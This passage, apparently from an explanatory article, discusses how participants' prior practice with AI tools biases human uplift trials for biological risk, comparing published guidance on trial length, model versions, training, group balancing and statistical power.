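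Longer trials let participants gain experience as they work, but they can't separate experience with the tool from experience in the domain. Paskov and colleagues note that the longer a trial runs, the more likely it is that companies will change the models partway through, participants will share what they have learned, or people in the control group will start using AI. In the wet-lab trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools for their tasks, even though the researchers had blocked such tools on the study's devices. Removing the four did not change the conclusions, but a six-month trial would give people many more opportunities to use AI.

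*Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed, while Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as they came out. A fixed version makes it easier to attribute any improvement to the participants, but allowing new versions makes the trial more like real life. A trial that takes half a year is also too slow to inform a decision about a model due for release next month. Its estimate of the learning curve could still help researchers interpret later, shorter trials, provided the curve does not change much from one model to the next.

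### Where published guidance disagrees

Researchers who run these trials agree that tool experience matters but disagree about how to handle it. Interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested choosing participants by their proficiency, balancing the groups by prior experience, giving everyone introductory training, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Training makes participants more alike, which helps if uneven skill is adding noise, but it also removes the differences a researcher needs to see whether experience matters. Balancing the groups keeps those differences and prevents practised users from all ending up in one group by chance.

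None of these methods corrects the bias unless someone first decides which attackers the trial should represent. Introductory training brings everyone up to only a few hours' practice, far below 150 hours. Statistical adjustment can't make up for people missing from the sample altogether. If the most experienced participant has used models for 50 hours, any estimate for 500 hours depends on the formula the analyst chose.

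Published advice also differs on whether trial participants are likely to be too inexperienced or too experienced with AI. Hong and colleagues worry that their trial understated what more proficient novices could do, and say it may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. *Principles and Guidelines* warns instead that results from people who are used to AI may not hold for those who aren't. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will use college students, who probably already know AI systems fairly well. All three can be right, because they concern different populations. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state which population, task and AI system their findings apply to, and that statement could naturally include a range of hours of AI use.

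The sharpest disagreement is about statistics. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for enough statistical power to detect differences between subgroups, as well as the stricter significance level. *Measuring skill-based uplift*, from Los Alamos, favours close observation over formal tests. It states that no study size is objectively optimal, but accepts that larger studies are more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI. Research on practice could combine the two approaches. Observers could first find out what practised users do differently, and a later trial could teach those habits to a random half of its participants. That would take less time than 150 hours of general practice and would test a more specific claim.

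Industry guidance has focused on other questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published a classification of biological safety evaluations by method and biological domain. Another of its briefs describes an emerging consensus among its members on a core biosafety threshold and gives initial guidance on the evidence for deciding whether a model has reached it. If a threshold is based on what novices can do, such guidance would need to specify how much practice they have with models. Otherwise, two companies could apply the same rule to the same model and reach different decisions because one tested it with newcomers and the other with daily users.

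The Forum also helped pay for the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues. A future trial of that size could split the group with AI into people with a few hours of practice and people with a few hundred. Comparing the two halves would give a direct estimate of the bias, though a rough one because each half would be small.
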